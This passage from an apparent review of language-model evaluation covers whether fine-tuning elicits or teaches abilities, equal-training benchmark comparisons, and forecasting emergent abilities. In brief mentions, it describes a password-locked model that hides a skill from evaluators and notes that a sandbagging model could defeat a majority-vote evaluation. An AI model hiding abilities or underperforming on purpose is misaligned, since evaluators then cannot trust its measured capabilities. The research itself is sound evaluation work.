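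In one case, the learner only has to find out which of several things to do. If a prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?", the expected reply could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which. With eight equally likely possibilities that all lead to different replies, the learner's loss is 3 bits on the first example and zero on later ones.

In another, the task consists of K separate facts, and the learner does well on an item only after seeing an example that involves the same fact. If knowing the fact saves Δ bits per item, and u is the number of examples divided by K, the expected excess per example is approximately

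$$\Delta\left(\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u}-e^{-u}\right)$$

This table compares the two cases for a saving of 2 bits per item, with 100 facts to learn in the second case:

| Examples | One example reveals the skill | Model must learn 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 bits each | 0.05 bits each |
| 20 | 0.10 bits each | 0.18 bits each |
| 180 | 0.01 bits each | 0.60 bits each |
| 500 | 0.004 bits each | 0.38 bits each |

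When one example reveals the skill, the total excess stays at 2 bits, so the excess per example falls from the start. When the model has to learn the facts, each new fact makes it better at predicting the test, so the excess per example rises at first. It peaks at about 179 examples, then falls as the examples start to repeat. By 500 examples, the model has absorbed about 192 bits.

Donoway and colleagues say that experiments confirm this difference in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and in a model trained on simple children's stories. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication. The task then behaved like one where the model already had the ability, and the amount of information the task needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is strong evidence that the measure responds to earlier knowledge, because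 the researchers changed that knowledge themselves.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

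Donoway and colleagues also relate the measure to the number of trained parameters. They observe that small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once they have to absorb more than a certain number of bits per parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when training brought out an existing ability and more than 1 bit when it taught a new one. They can't yet explain these values theoretically.

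### Using the measure on sixteen examples

This measure is hard to apply to few-shot fine-tuning in practice. With Mosbach and colleagues' settings, the first pass over 16 examples takes only two tiny steps, so the model would encode all 16 answers almost as badly as before training. If each answer took 2 bits during that pass and 0.32 bits at the end of training, the excess would be about 27 bits whether the later passes revealed an ability or taught one.

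An evaluator could avoid this problem by training a fresh copy of the model to completion on the first example, another on the first two, and so on, and recording how well each copy predicts the next answer. With 16 examples, this takes at most 16 short runs. The result depends on the training procedure, so it can only be compared with results from the same procedure. It also varies with the choice and order of examples, but averaging over several support sets would reduce this noise.

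A more basic problem is that some teaching needs very little information. If a model has never seen a letter-shifting cipher but works out the rule from one example, its excess will be as low as if it had already known the cipher. Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can be enough for a model that only has to choose among abilities it already has, but the same mathematics applies to a model that chooses among simple rules it has never used.

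An evaluator can also mistake learning the answer format for the release of a hidden skill, because a model picks up a phrase like "The answer is" within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. They write in their main text that learning a format can make the excess per example fall before it rises, but in the calculation in their appendix it rises from the start. The shape of the curve over the first few examples is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the examples revealed an ability or taught it.

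Counting only the answer tokens creates a new problem when the examples contain worked solutions. If the model also trains on the working, it can learn a method from text that the evaluator never counted. The questions aren't counted either, because Bob has them from the beginning, so the model could learn a useful fact from a question without adding to the excess.

The measure also depends on the starting weights. A model that learned most of a skill during meta-training may absorb little from further examples of it. To draw a conclusion about the released model, the evaluator has to start from the released weights or count the meta-training data too. The theory currently covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to an ability that the evaluator brought out with rewards.

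### What the original model could already produce

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that training brings out a capability when it raises the probability of answers the original model could already give, and creates one when it makes new answers reachable.

They borrow some mathematics from physics, where free energy combines a system's energy with its disorder. Reinforcement learning on language models often rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let p₀ be the original probability of an answer y to a prompt x, R its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off gives each answer the probability

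$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies every original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

This factor can be very large. Suppose a model gives a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong ones earn 0. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 148, and the success rate rises to only 1.5%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the success rate reaches 69%. Training only made an existing answer more common, though an observer would probably think the second model had acquired a new ability.

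If the original probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it. In practice, though, a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so on a strict reading nearly everything was possible from the start. Li and Liu therefore use the idea of accessible support, meaning the behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, searching and training. They distinguish four situations:

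| Target behaviour | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|
| The model already produces it regularly | Makes it more reliable |
| It appears only among many attempts | Makes a rare success common |
| It requires a chain of unlikely steps | Needs search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
| The model never produces it | Needs new information or a different model |

They use this to reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning only brings out abilities while reinforcement learning creates them. Demonstrations from a stronger model can contain solutions the tested model would never have found, and reinforcement learning may only amplify answers the tested model already gives. An evaluator therefore learns more from knowing where the training answers came from than from knowing which method was used.

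In expert iteration, the model writes all its own training answers, so a single round can only favour answers it already produced. But over many rounds the changes can add up, even if each one is small, until the model gives answers that the original would almost never have produced.

### Testing accessibility by sampling

An evaluator can test whether the original model could already produce correct answers by asking it each question many times. Suppose it solves 35% of a set of written problems on the first attempt, and training raises this to 59%. Given 1,000 attempts per problem, the original model solves 70% at least once. If nearly all the newly solved problems are among that 70%, training probably made rare successes more common. It becomes more likely that training taught the ability if the original model failed all 1,000 attempts on many of the newly solved problems.

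This test doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random will soon pick every option. Even on written problems, a model can reach the right final number through faulty reasoning, so the evaluator should read some of the successful attempts.

Sampling can also miss an ability the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to produce random text unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a thousand samples from that model would probably contain no correct solutions. An evaluator would conclude that later training had created the ability, although the right prompt could have brought it out before then. Accessible support therefore has to include what the model can produce from prompts the evaluator hasn't thought of, and sampling from known prompts gives only a lower bound on it.

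Li and Liu acknowledge that no single way of estimating accessible support is correct, and that the answer depends on the budget. They describe their physics terms as a way of organising the argument. Their paper argues for a position without testing it experimentally, so the four situations are more useful for planning a test than for classifying its result.

### Simple controls for teaching

Evaluators can also learn a lot from ordinary comparisons. For example, the earlier model might again score 35% before training and 59% after it, but on a four-option test with 16 examples.

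The first control is to shuffle the correct answers among the training questions. The model still sees the format and the subject, but the examples no longer show how questions relate to answers. If the score rises to 47%, half of the 24-point gain needed no correct answers, so the examples can't have taught that half by showing what was right. If it stays at 35%, the correct answers may have taught the skill, or they may have been needed to get the model to use a skill it already had. Many passes over wrong answers can also train a model to answer badly, so the evaluator should measure the score at several points early in training.

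Another control is to write test items that depend on facts absent from the examples. An evaluator testing knowledge of plant diseases could train the model on diseases of wheat and rice, then test it on diseases of fruit trees. If the score on fruit trees rises from 35% to 57%, the examples didn't supply the facts needed for the additional correct answers. But they could still have taught a method that works for every plant, such as ruling out viruses when the symptoms include mould.

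An evaluator can test how easily 16 examples teach a method by giving the model the same training on an invented task. The task should be about as complicated as the real one but follow rules that the model can't have met before, like the invented algebraic operation in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. If the model's score rises only from 25% to 28%, 16 examples appear to teach it very little, so teaching is an unlikely explanation for the 24-point gain on the real task. If the score rises from 25% to 50%, the evaluator can't rule out that the real examples taught just as much.

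The invented task also helps to show whether a weaker model gains less from the real examples only because it learns more slowly. If both models learn the invented task equally fast, slow learning is a poor explanation, and the stronger model's larger gain probably reflects something it already had. The weaker model's gain doesn't show how much of the stronger model's gain came from teaching, because normal models may also have abilities that tests miss. Several in the auditing study improved after training on one example.

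A model's training history can also help show whether the examples revealed an ability or taught it. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Kane and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that unlearning methods left the abilities in place and that a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted behaviour back. If a developer says it has removed a skill and 16 examples restore it, the skill was probably still in the weights. Evaluators can check this by comparing the model with a similar one that never learned the subject. If the second model needs 2,000 examples to reach the same score, the 16 examples can't have taught the first model the whole skill.

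### A matter of degree

In experiments, revealing an ability looks quite distinct from teaching one. The thresholds that Donoway and colleagues observed differ by a factor of roughly 100 between the two cases, and *Bits That Count* reports similarly large differences in the information needed. An evaluator can reasonably classify a task that falls clearly on one side.

But these differences don't imply a natural boundary between revealing an ability and teaching it. Suppose a model has learned nine of a procedure's ten steps, so it fails the whole test. One example of the missing step could raise its score from 0% to 90%, using very few bits and perhaps very few parameters. By most of these measures the model would seem to have had the ability already, but before training it could not do the task. If it had known only five of the steps, the same measures would give intermediate results.

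The experiment that taught multiplication in advance also suggests a continuum between teaching and elicitation. More preparation presumably moves a task closer to elicitation, and the theory defines no point where one becomes the other. These results fit well with Harding and Sharadin's view that fine-tuning and original training differ only in degree. Li and Liu's definition leads to the same conclusion, because an answer that is out of reach with 100 samples may be within reach with 10,000.

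It is hardest to tell whether the examples taught an ability or revealed it when the ability is a short, simple rule. Such a rule needs so little information that neither a limit on parameters nor a count of bits can rule out teaching, and the model will probably also learn an equally simple invented rule from a few examples. An evaluator can still report that the released model was at most one short rule away from the ability. The evidence can be much stronger for knowledge that would fill many pages, such as a vocabulary or the properties of thousands of chemicals, because a few examples cannot contain that much information.

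## Comparing models after equal preparation

People often use benchmark scores to decide which of several models is best. The comparison can mislead even when the test and conditions are the same for every model, because some models have been trained on far more questions of that kind. One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples before testing.

### Practice without the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of practice "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, where the test items themselves get into the training data. A student who has practiced on hundreds of multiple-choice questions from other sources will do better on a multiple-choice exam without having seen the exam paper.

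Models get this practice in several ways. The pretraining data for Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions paired with answers. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 based partly on how different mixes affected benchmark scores. This method can favour exam-like text even if nobody adds it deliberately.

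Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers let everyone train that way. But *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats one form of it, deliberately training on benchmark datasets, as manipulation of the rankings. Outsiders rarely know how much a model has been trained for a test, because most developers don't publish their training data.

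### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions), with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe these practices in their technical reports.

Newer models often had more pretraining, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute C, in arithmetic operations, as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many weights but only 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³, so the two count as roughly equal. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

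$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is compute, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a take-off point c_e, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and tested them all again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both sets are thousands of times larger than the 16 examples of a typical few-shot experiment. Each model went through the data three times, and the fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with 400 hours for the testing.

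After this training, the gap was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the training, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. The gap on MMLU was still about half a point when the researchers gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates, so the result did not depend on training settings that happened to suit older models.

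They also created a similar gap on purpose. They trained copies of the larger, older models for one pass over the practice data and compared them with the originals. Then they fine-tuned both groups on the same data. The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU, before equal training | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
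| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Extra practice can therefore produce a lead as large as the one newer models had, and equal training can remove it.

### Better at the format or better at the subject

On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead came from the question format. The usual test lists four options, and the model answers with a letter. In a cloze test, the evaluator leaves out the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU as a cloze test, the newer models had no significant lead.

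Changing the question format could also create a lead for newer models. They had no lead on the standard cloze versions of HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same items with lettered options. Memorisation would be a poor explanation, since both versions used the same items. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data, which was not specific to either benchmark, removed the lead again.

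The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because 600,000 problems can teach a model a lot of mathematics. The older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer models could already do.

The adjustment also worked less well when the practice data matched the test poorly. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, equal training reduced the newer models' lead by only 19%. On the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, it reduced the lead by 33%. Both leads remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that most of their practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice at answering with later letters such as E or F. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on the original practice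 data removed the lead.

Equal training also changed how individual models ranked. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved 21, and 4.8 places on MMLU. Before the training, every Pythia model scored close to chance and Qwen 1.5 looked far better. Afterwards, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families all scored about as well as expected from their pretraining compute.

### Emergence at smaller scales

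Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score no better than chance and larger ones improve sharply beyond a certain size. This makes the ability hard to predict from small models. On MMLU, the older models began to score above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M. The small models had failed partly because they couldn't handle the format.

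A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fit the scores better, explaining 63% of the variation between models before the practice and 95% after 64,000 questions. GSM8K showed a similar change. The take-off point moved to smaller models instead of disappearing, but little of the sudden jump remained within the range of sizes tested.

Another explanation for emergence, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is that accuracy doesn't measure how close a model is to the right answer. They recommend the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained with the Brier score, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Cloze testing did produce a smoother curve without fine-tuning, so it can address the problem with less compute when the purpose is to test knowledge.

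### Whether benchmarks agree on the best model

If unequal preparation distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are better, because a model may have been prepared for one test and not another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using a procedure they call train-before-test.

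They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. A is ahead of B and C in both rankings, but the order of B and C differs. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one isn't, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

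The models had up to 14 billion weights, and each benchmark supplied between 1,000 and 50,000 training examples. For every combination of model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for five passes at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a validation set. That gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal training, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks order a pair of models the same way 76% of the time on average before training and 88% after, so equal training halves the disagreements.

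Some of the direct results were odd. On NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th out of 61, one place behind a version of GPT-2 with 335 million weights. After training, it ranked 14th. Qwen1.5-14B almost certainly knows more facts than the much smaller GPT-2, so its direct answers were probably in the wrong form. The average agreement between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before training to 0.74 after.

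Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the overall average to only 0.61. In-context learning therefore gave some of the benefit, but much of the disagreement remained.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, most of them small, did not improve on them after fine-tuning. Chance variation in the test items is a less likely explanation for the result, because tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items.

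### Perplexity and a single general level

Training also brought the benchmark rankings closer to a ranking of the models by how well they predict ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts, all from 2025 and newer than every model in the study. They left out the Gemma models because their software gave unreliable perplexity measurements for them. The average tau between the perplexity and benchmark rankings was 0.48 under direct evaluation and 0.74 after training.

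For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings afterward, with an average tau of 0.78. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the rankings reflect something already in the models rather than a side effect of fine-tuning. That seems right, but a model that predicts text well may also learn faster, so the result doesn't separate existing knowledge from speed of learning. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, because training a model to follow instructions tends to worsen its predictions of ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores.

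Zhang and colleagues also asked how many separate abilities they needed to explain all the scores. In the simplest case, a single number for each model would be enough:

$$s_{ij}\approx m_i+a_i\,g_j$$

Here, s is model j's score on benchmark i, m is the average score on that benchmark, g is the model's general level, and a is how much the score changes per unit of g. A model with a level of 1 scores 10 points above average on a benchmark where a is 10 and 4 points above average where a is 4. Once the averages are subtracted, a table of scores with this structure has rank one. The best rank-one approximation accounted for 70% of the variation in the direct scores, 86% after equal training, and 93% for the Qwen models alone. The general level rose with pretraining compute.

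Much of this regularity comes from comparing very small models with much larger ones, which are better at nearly everything. Agreement was lower when Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size:

| Billions of weights | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
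| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helped in every group, but among models of 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks still agreed on only about 64% of pairs of models, where chance would give 50%. A benchmark close to the intended use is therefore still worth having when choosing among models of this size.

The training may also erase real differences between models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra variation under direct evaluation comes from unequal exposure to the benchmark tasks. But if a developer has trained one model heavily on medicine, its lead on medical questions is useful to a doctor, even if the other models could catch up after training on tens of thousands of questions.

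### One labelled example and a majority vote

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

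Their alternative needs one labelled example. The first stage trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning, much as in the one-problem experiments of Wang, Yang and colleagues. The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the trainer rewards whichever answer is most common. If 14 attempts give the answer 12, ten give 15 and the rest are scattered, the trainer rewards those 14, whether or not 12 is correct.

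This breaks the usual rule against training on test items, though the training does not use their correct answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. Changing the labelled example moved the result by less than one point.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had built by training it further in mathematical reasoning. In their papers, those teams had reported scores an average of 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the others. They found a similar pattern on four sets of mathematics problems and with a smaller Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on solutions from a much stronger model, stayed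 ahead.

They also compared a 3-billion-weight Llama model with Oat-Zero-3B, a reasoning model based on it:

| Test | Model | Direct score | After the two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500 | Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Oat-Zero-3B | 14.7% | 12.5% |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. The base model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5% supports this conclusion, since the model can't have learned much new mathematics from one labelled example and its own votes. But the direct scores come from earlier papers, whose prompts and length limits may have differed, and the 27-point gap has the same weakness. Oat-Zero-3B scored nearly 4 points lower on MATH500 after the extra training, which suggests that the two columns aren't fully comparable.

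The base models also went through reinforcement learning to catch up. With the MATH500 settings, the second stage alone involves 38,400 sampled answers. The experiment shows that the models could reach similar scores with almost no labelled data, but not that someone typing a problem into the base model without this training would get equally good reasoning.

On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, the method raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage used four labelled cases, one for each possible diagnosis. When Wang and Heckel skipped this stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25%, the same as guessing. The voting failed because unanimous answers always win, so a sandbagging model that kept giving the same wrong answer would also defeat the second stage.

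The method is fairly fast. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary fine-tuning on a large mathematics collection took 32 times as long. The method also raised the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel say it doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

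### Fast learners and useful models

Equal training may favour models that learn quickly over models that are more useful now. *No Second Run* (2026) gives this objection some support. It fine-tunes different base models on the same data and records how many points each gains for every tenfold increase in the number of examples, which it calls learning aptitude. A model with a lower initial score but a higher aptitude can eventually overtake one that started ahead.

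In an invented example, model A scores 60% after 100 examples and gains 4 points with each tenfold increase in examples, while model B scores 50% and gains 9.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 72% | 77% |

Giving both models the same data makes the comparison even-handed, but the ranking can still depend on how much data the evaluator chooses. For example, an evaluator who trains both models on 1,000 examples ranks A first, and one who uses 100,000 ranks B first.

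Zhang and colleagues reply that a direct score measures how well a model works as released, which matters to someone who will use it unchanged. A score after equal training measures what they call the model's potential, which matters to a developer choosing a model to adapt. They don't propose to replace direct evaluation. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) provides separate evidence that direct scores and potential can differ. Base models' accuracy on common knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with their HealthBench scores after instruction tuning. HealthBench tests open-ended answers about health.

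This answers the objection well as long as people use each score for its own purpose. But a model's potential depends on the amount and kind of training it gets, as models A and B show, so the score means little unless both are reported with it.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to few-shot fine-tuning, because none of these studies ranked models after supervised fine-tuning on only a handful of examples. With five examples in the prompt, agreement between benchmarks rose about a third of the way from its level under direct testing to its level after full training. A small support set may therefore remove only part of the advantage of practised models.

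## Predicting later models from how present ones adapt

If a small model fails a task when prompted but succeeds after fine-tuning, a larger model of the same kind may soon succeed from a prompt alone. An evaluator could then use the small model's fine-tuned score as an early warning about models that nobody has trained yet. Prompted scores are of little use for this when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

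### The point of emergence

Snell and colleagues measure how advanced a model is by its pretraining loss, the average loss on ordinary text, instead of its size. A lower loss means a better model. They describe the score on a task as

$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score of models that can't do the task, such as 25% for guessing among four options. E is the point of emergence, the loss at which scores start to rise, and A is how fast they rise after that.

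The study used OpenLLaMA, a 2023 series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested copies saved at many stages of training. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). When prompted, the 3-billion-parameter models did no better than trivial guessing, while the larger ones improved on all four benchmarks before the end of their training.

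After fine-tuning, the score curve had the same shape but began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, so weaker models succeeded. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the point of emergence to even weaker models. Models of different sizes behaved alike if they had the same pretraining loss.

On MMLU, training a LoRA adapter of rank 1 moved the point about as far as training every weight. Going from zero to five examples in the prompt had no meaningful effect. A small model's in-context score therefore can't replace its fine-tuned score in this method, at least with only five examples.

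### The emergence law

The emergence law relates the point of emergence to the number of fine-tuning examples D:

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

The evaluator estimates k, α and C from fine-tuned small models, then sets D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose the fit gives k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms:

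| Examples | Point of emergence (loss) |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.25 |
| 300 | 2.07 |
| 5 (prompt only) | 1.84 |

A model with a loss of 1.95 scores above the floor after fine-tuning on 300 examples, but not when prompted. If the floor is 25% and scores rise by 100 points for each unit that loss falls, this model scores 37% after fine-tuning and 25% when prompted. Prompting should start to work once a later model's loss falls below 1.84.

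Nobody observes E directly, so Snell and colleagues substituted the law into the equation for the score and fitted A, B, k, α and C together. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned six to nine saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of the training data, drawing two subsets of each size. The smallest subsets, often a few hundred examples, are the most informative about what happens with almost no data, so the fit gave them more weight. The fitting program started from 100,000 combinations of values and kept the best result. A separate sampling procedure gave a range of plausible estimates.

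### How far ahead it predicted

Snell and colleagues compared the forecasts with the larger models' prompted scores. They measured error in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 0.1 nats. To see how early a forecast could succeed, they left out the most advanced copies of the 3-billion-parameter model. They measured a forecast's lead as the compute needed to train the earliest model that succeeds when prompted, divided by the compute used to train the best model in the fit.

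| Benchmark | Error with all copies | Error of earliest success | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.076 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.044 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.026 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The 0.1 limit is fairly generous, because 0.1 nats is the difference between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's Llama 2 series. The GSM8K lead is also less certain than it looks, because a forecast using one more copy of the model had an error of 0.110, just over the limit.

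The method can produce large errors. Leaving out one more copy on MMLU raised the error from 0.076 to 0.664. On CommonsenseQA, using only one of the two random subsets of each size gave an error of 1.557 with one set of draws and 0.035 with the other. An evaluator forecasting a future model couldn't tell which set gave the more accurate forecast.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. When prompted, even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

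The APPS forecast assumes that the larger model trains on the same kind of data. This matters because OpenLLaMA's second version, which used different data, began to succeed on MMLU earlier than the first. The method predicted this order correctly, but only after small models from both versions were fine-tuned. Developers often change their data between generations, so a forecast based on one generation's small models may not apply to a large model from the next.

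Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the small model already has or speeds up learning it. Either way, the forecast works as long as the pattern continues, but it also depends on what the benchmark measures. Much of the sudden jump on MMLU and GSM8K disappears once every model has had the same training for the task.

### Hints instead of fine-tuning

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names the fourfold range as a limit of the method. Related work on newer models extends the range much further by giving small models hints. In one version, described in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) put a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden. They tested Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On GSM8K without hints, the models scored near zero until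 10²² operations. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

In its simplest form, their equation for accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}$$

C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, showing half the solution has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fitted this version to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast a larger model's ordinary score.

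With hints, models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations were enough to forecast the score of the 10²³ model, which used a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. For this result, however, the hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word. Across Delphi and several released model families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

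These results don't test the emergence law. But van Adrichem and colleagues list adapting a model to the task as another possible kind of help, so an evaluator could try using the number of fine-tuning examples as H. Hints require worked solutions or a stronger model, and an evaluator may have neither for the most advanced abilities.

### Learning aptitude

The learning-aptitude measure from *No Second Run* can forecast what the same model will do with more fine-tuning data. It starts from a line fitted to the model's scores during fine-tuning:

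$$s(N)=b+k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here s is the score after N units of data, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the fitted score at that point and k is the slope. The fit leaves out the original model. Neither b nor k is enough alone, so the measure combines them to estimate how much data a model needs to reach a target score s*:

$$N^*=N_0\cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$$

Suppose one model starts at 40% and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in data, and another starts at 30% and gains 12. The lines cross where the second model has made up 10 points at 7 points per tenfold step:

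$$\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}=\frac{40-30}{12-5}\approx1.43,\qquad \frac{N}{N_0}\approx27$$

If the first measurement used 100 examples, the faster learner catches up at about 2,700 examples, where both models score about 47%. The faster learner needs about 32,000 examples to reach 60%, while the other needs a million.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes. If the faster model really gains 10 points per step instead of 12, the lines cross at 100 times the starting data, and if it gains 14, they cross at 13 times. A slope measured with a few hundred test items can easily be off by 2 points.

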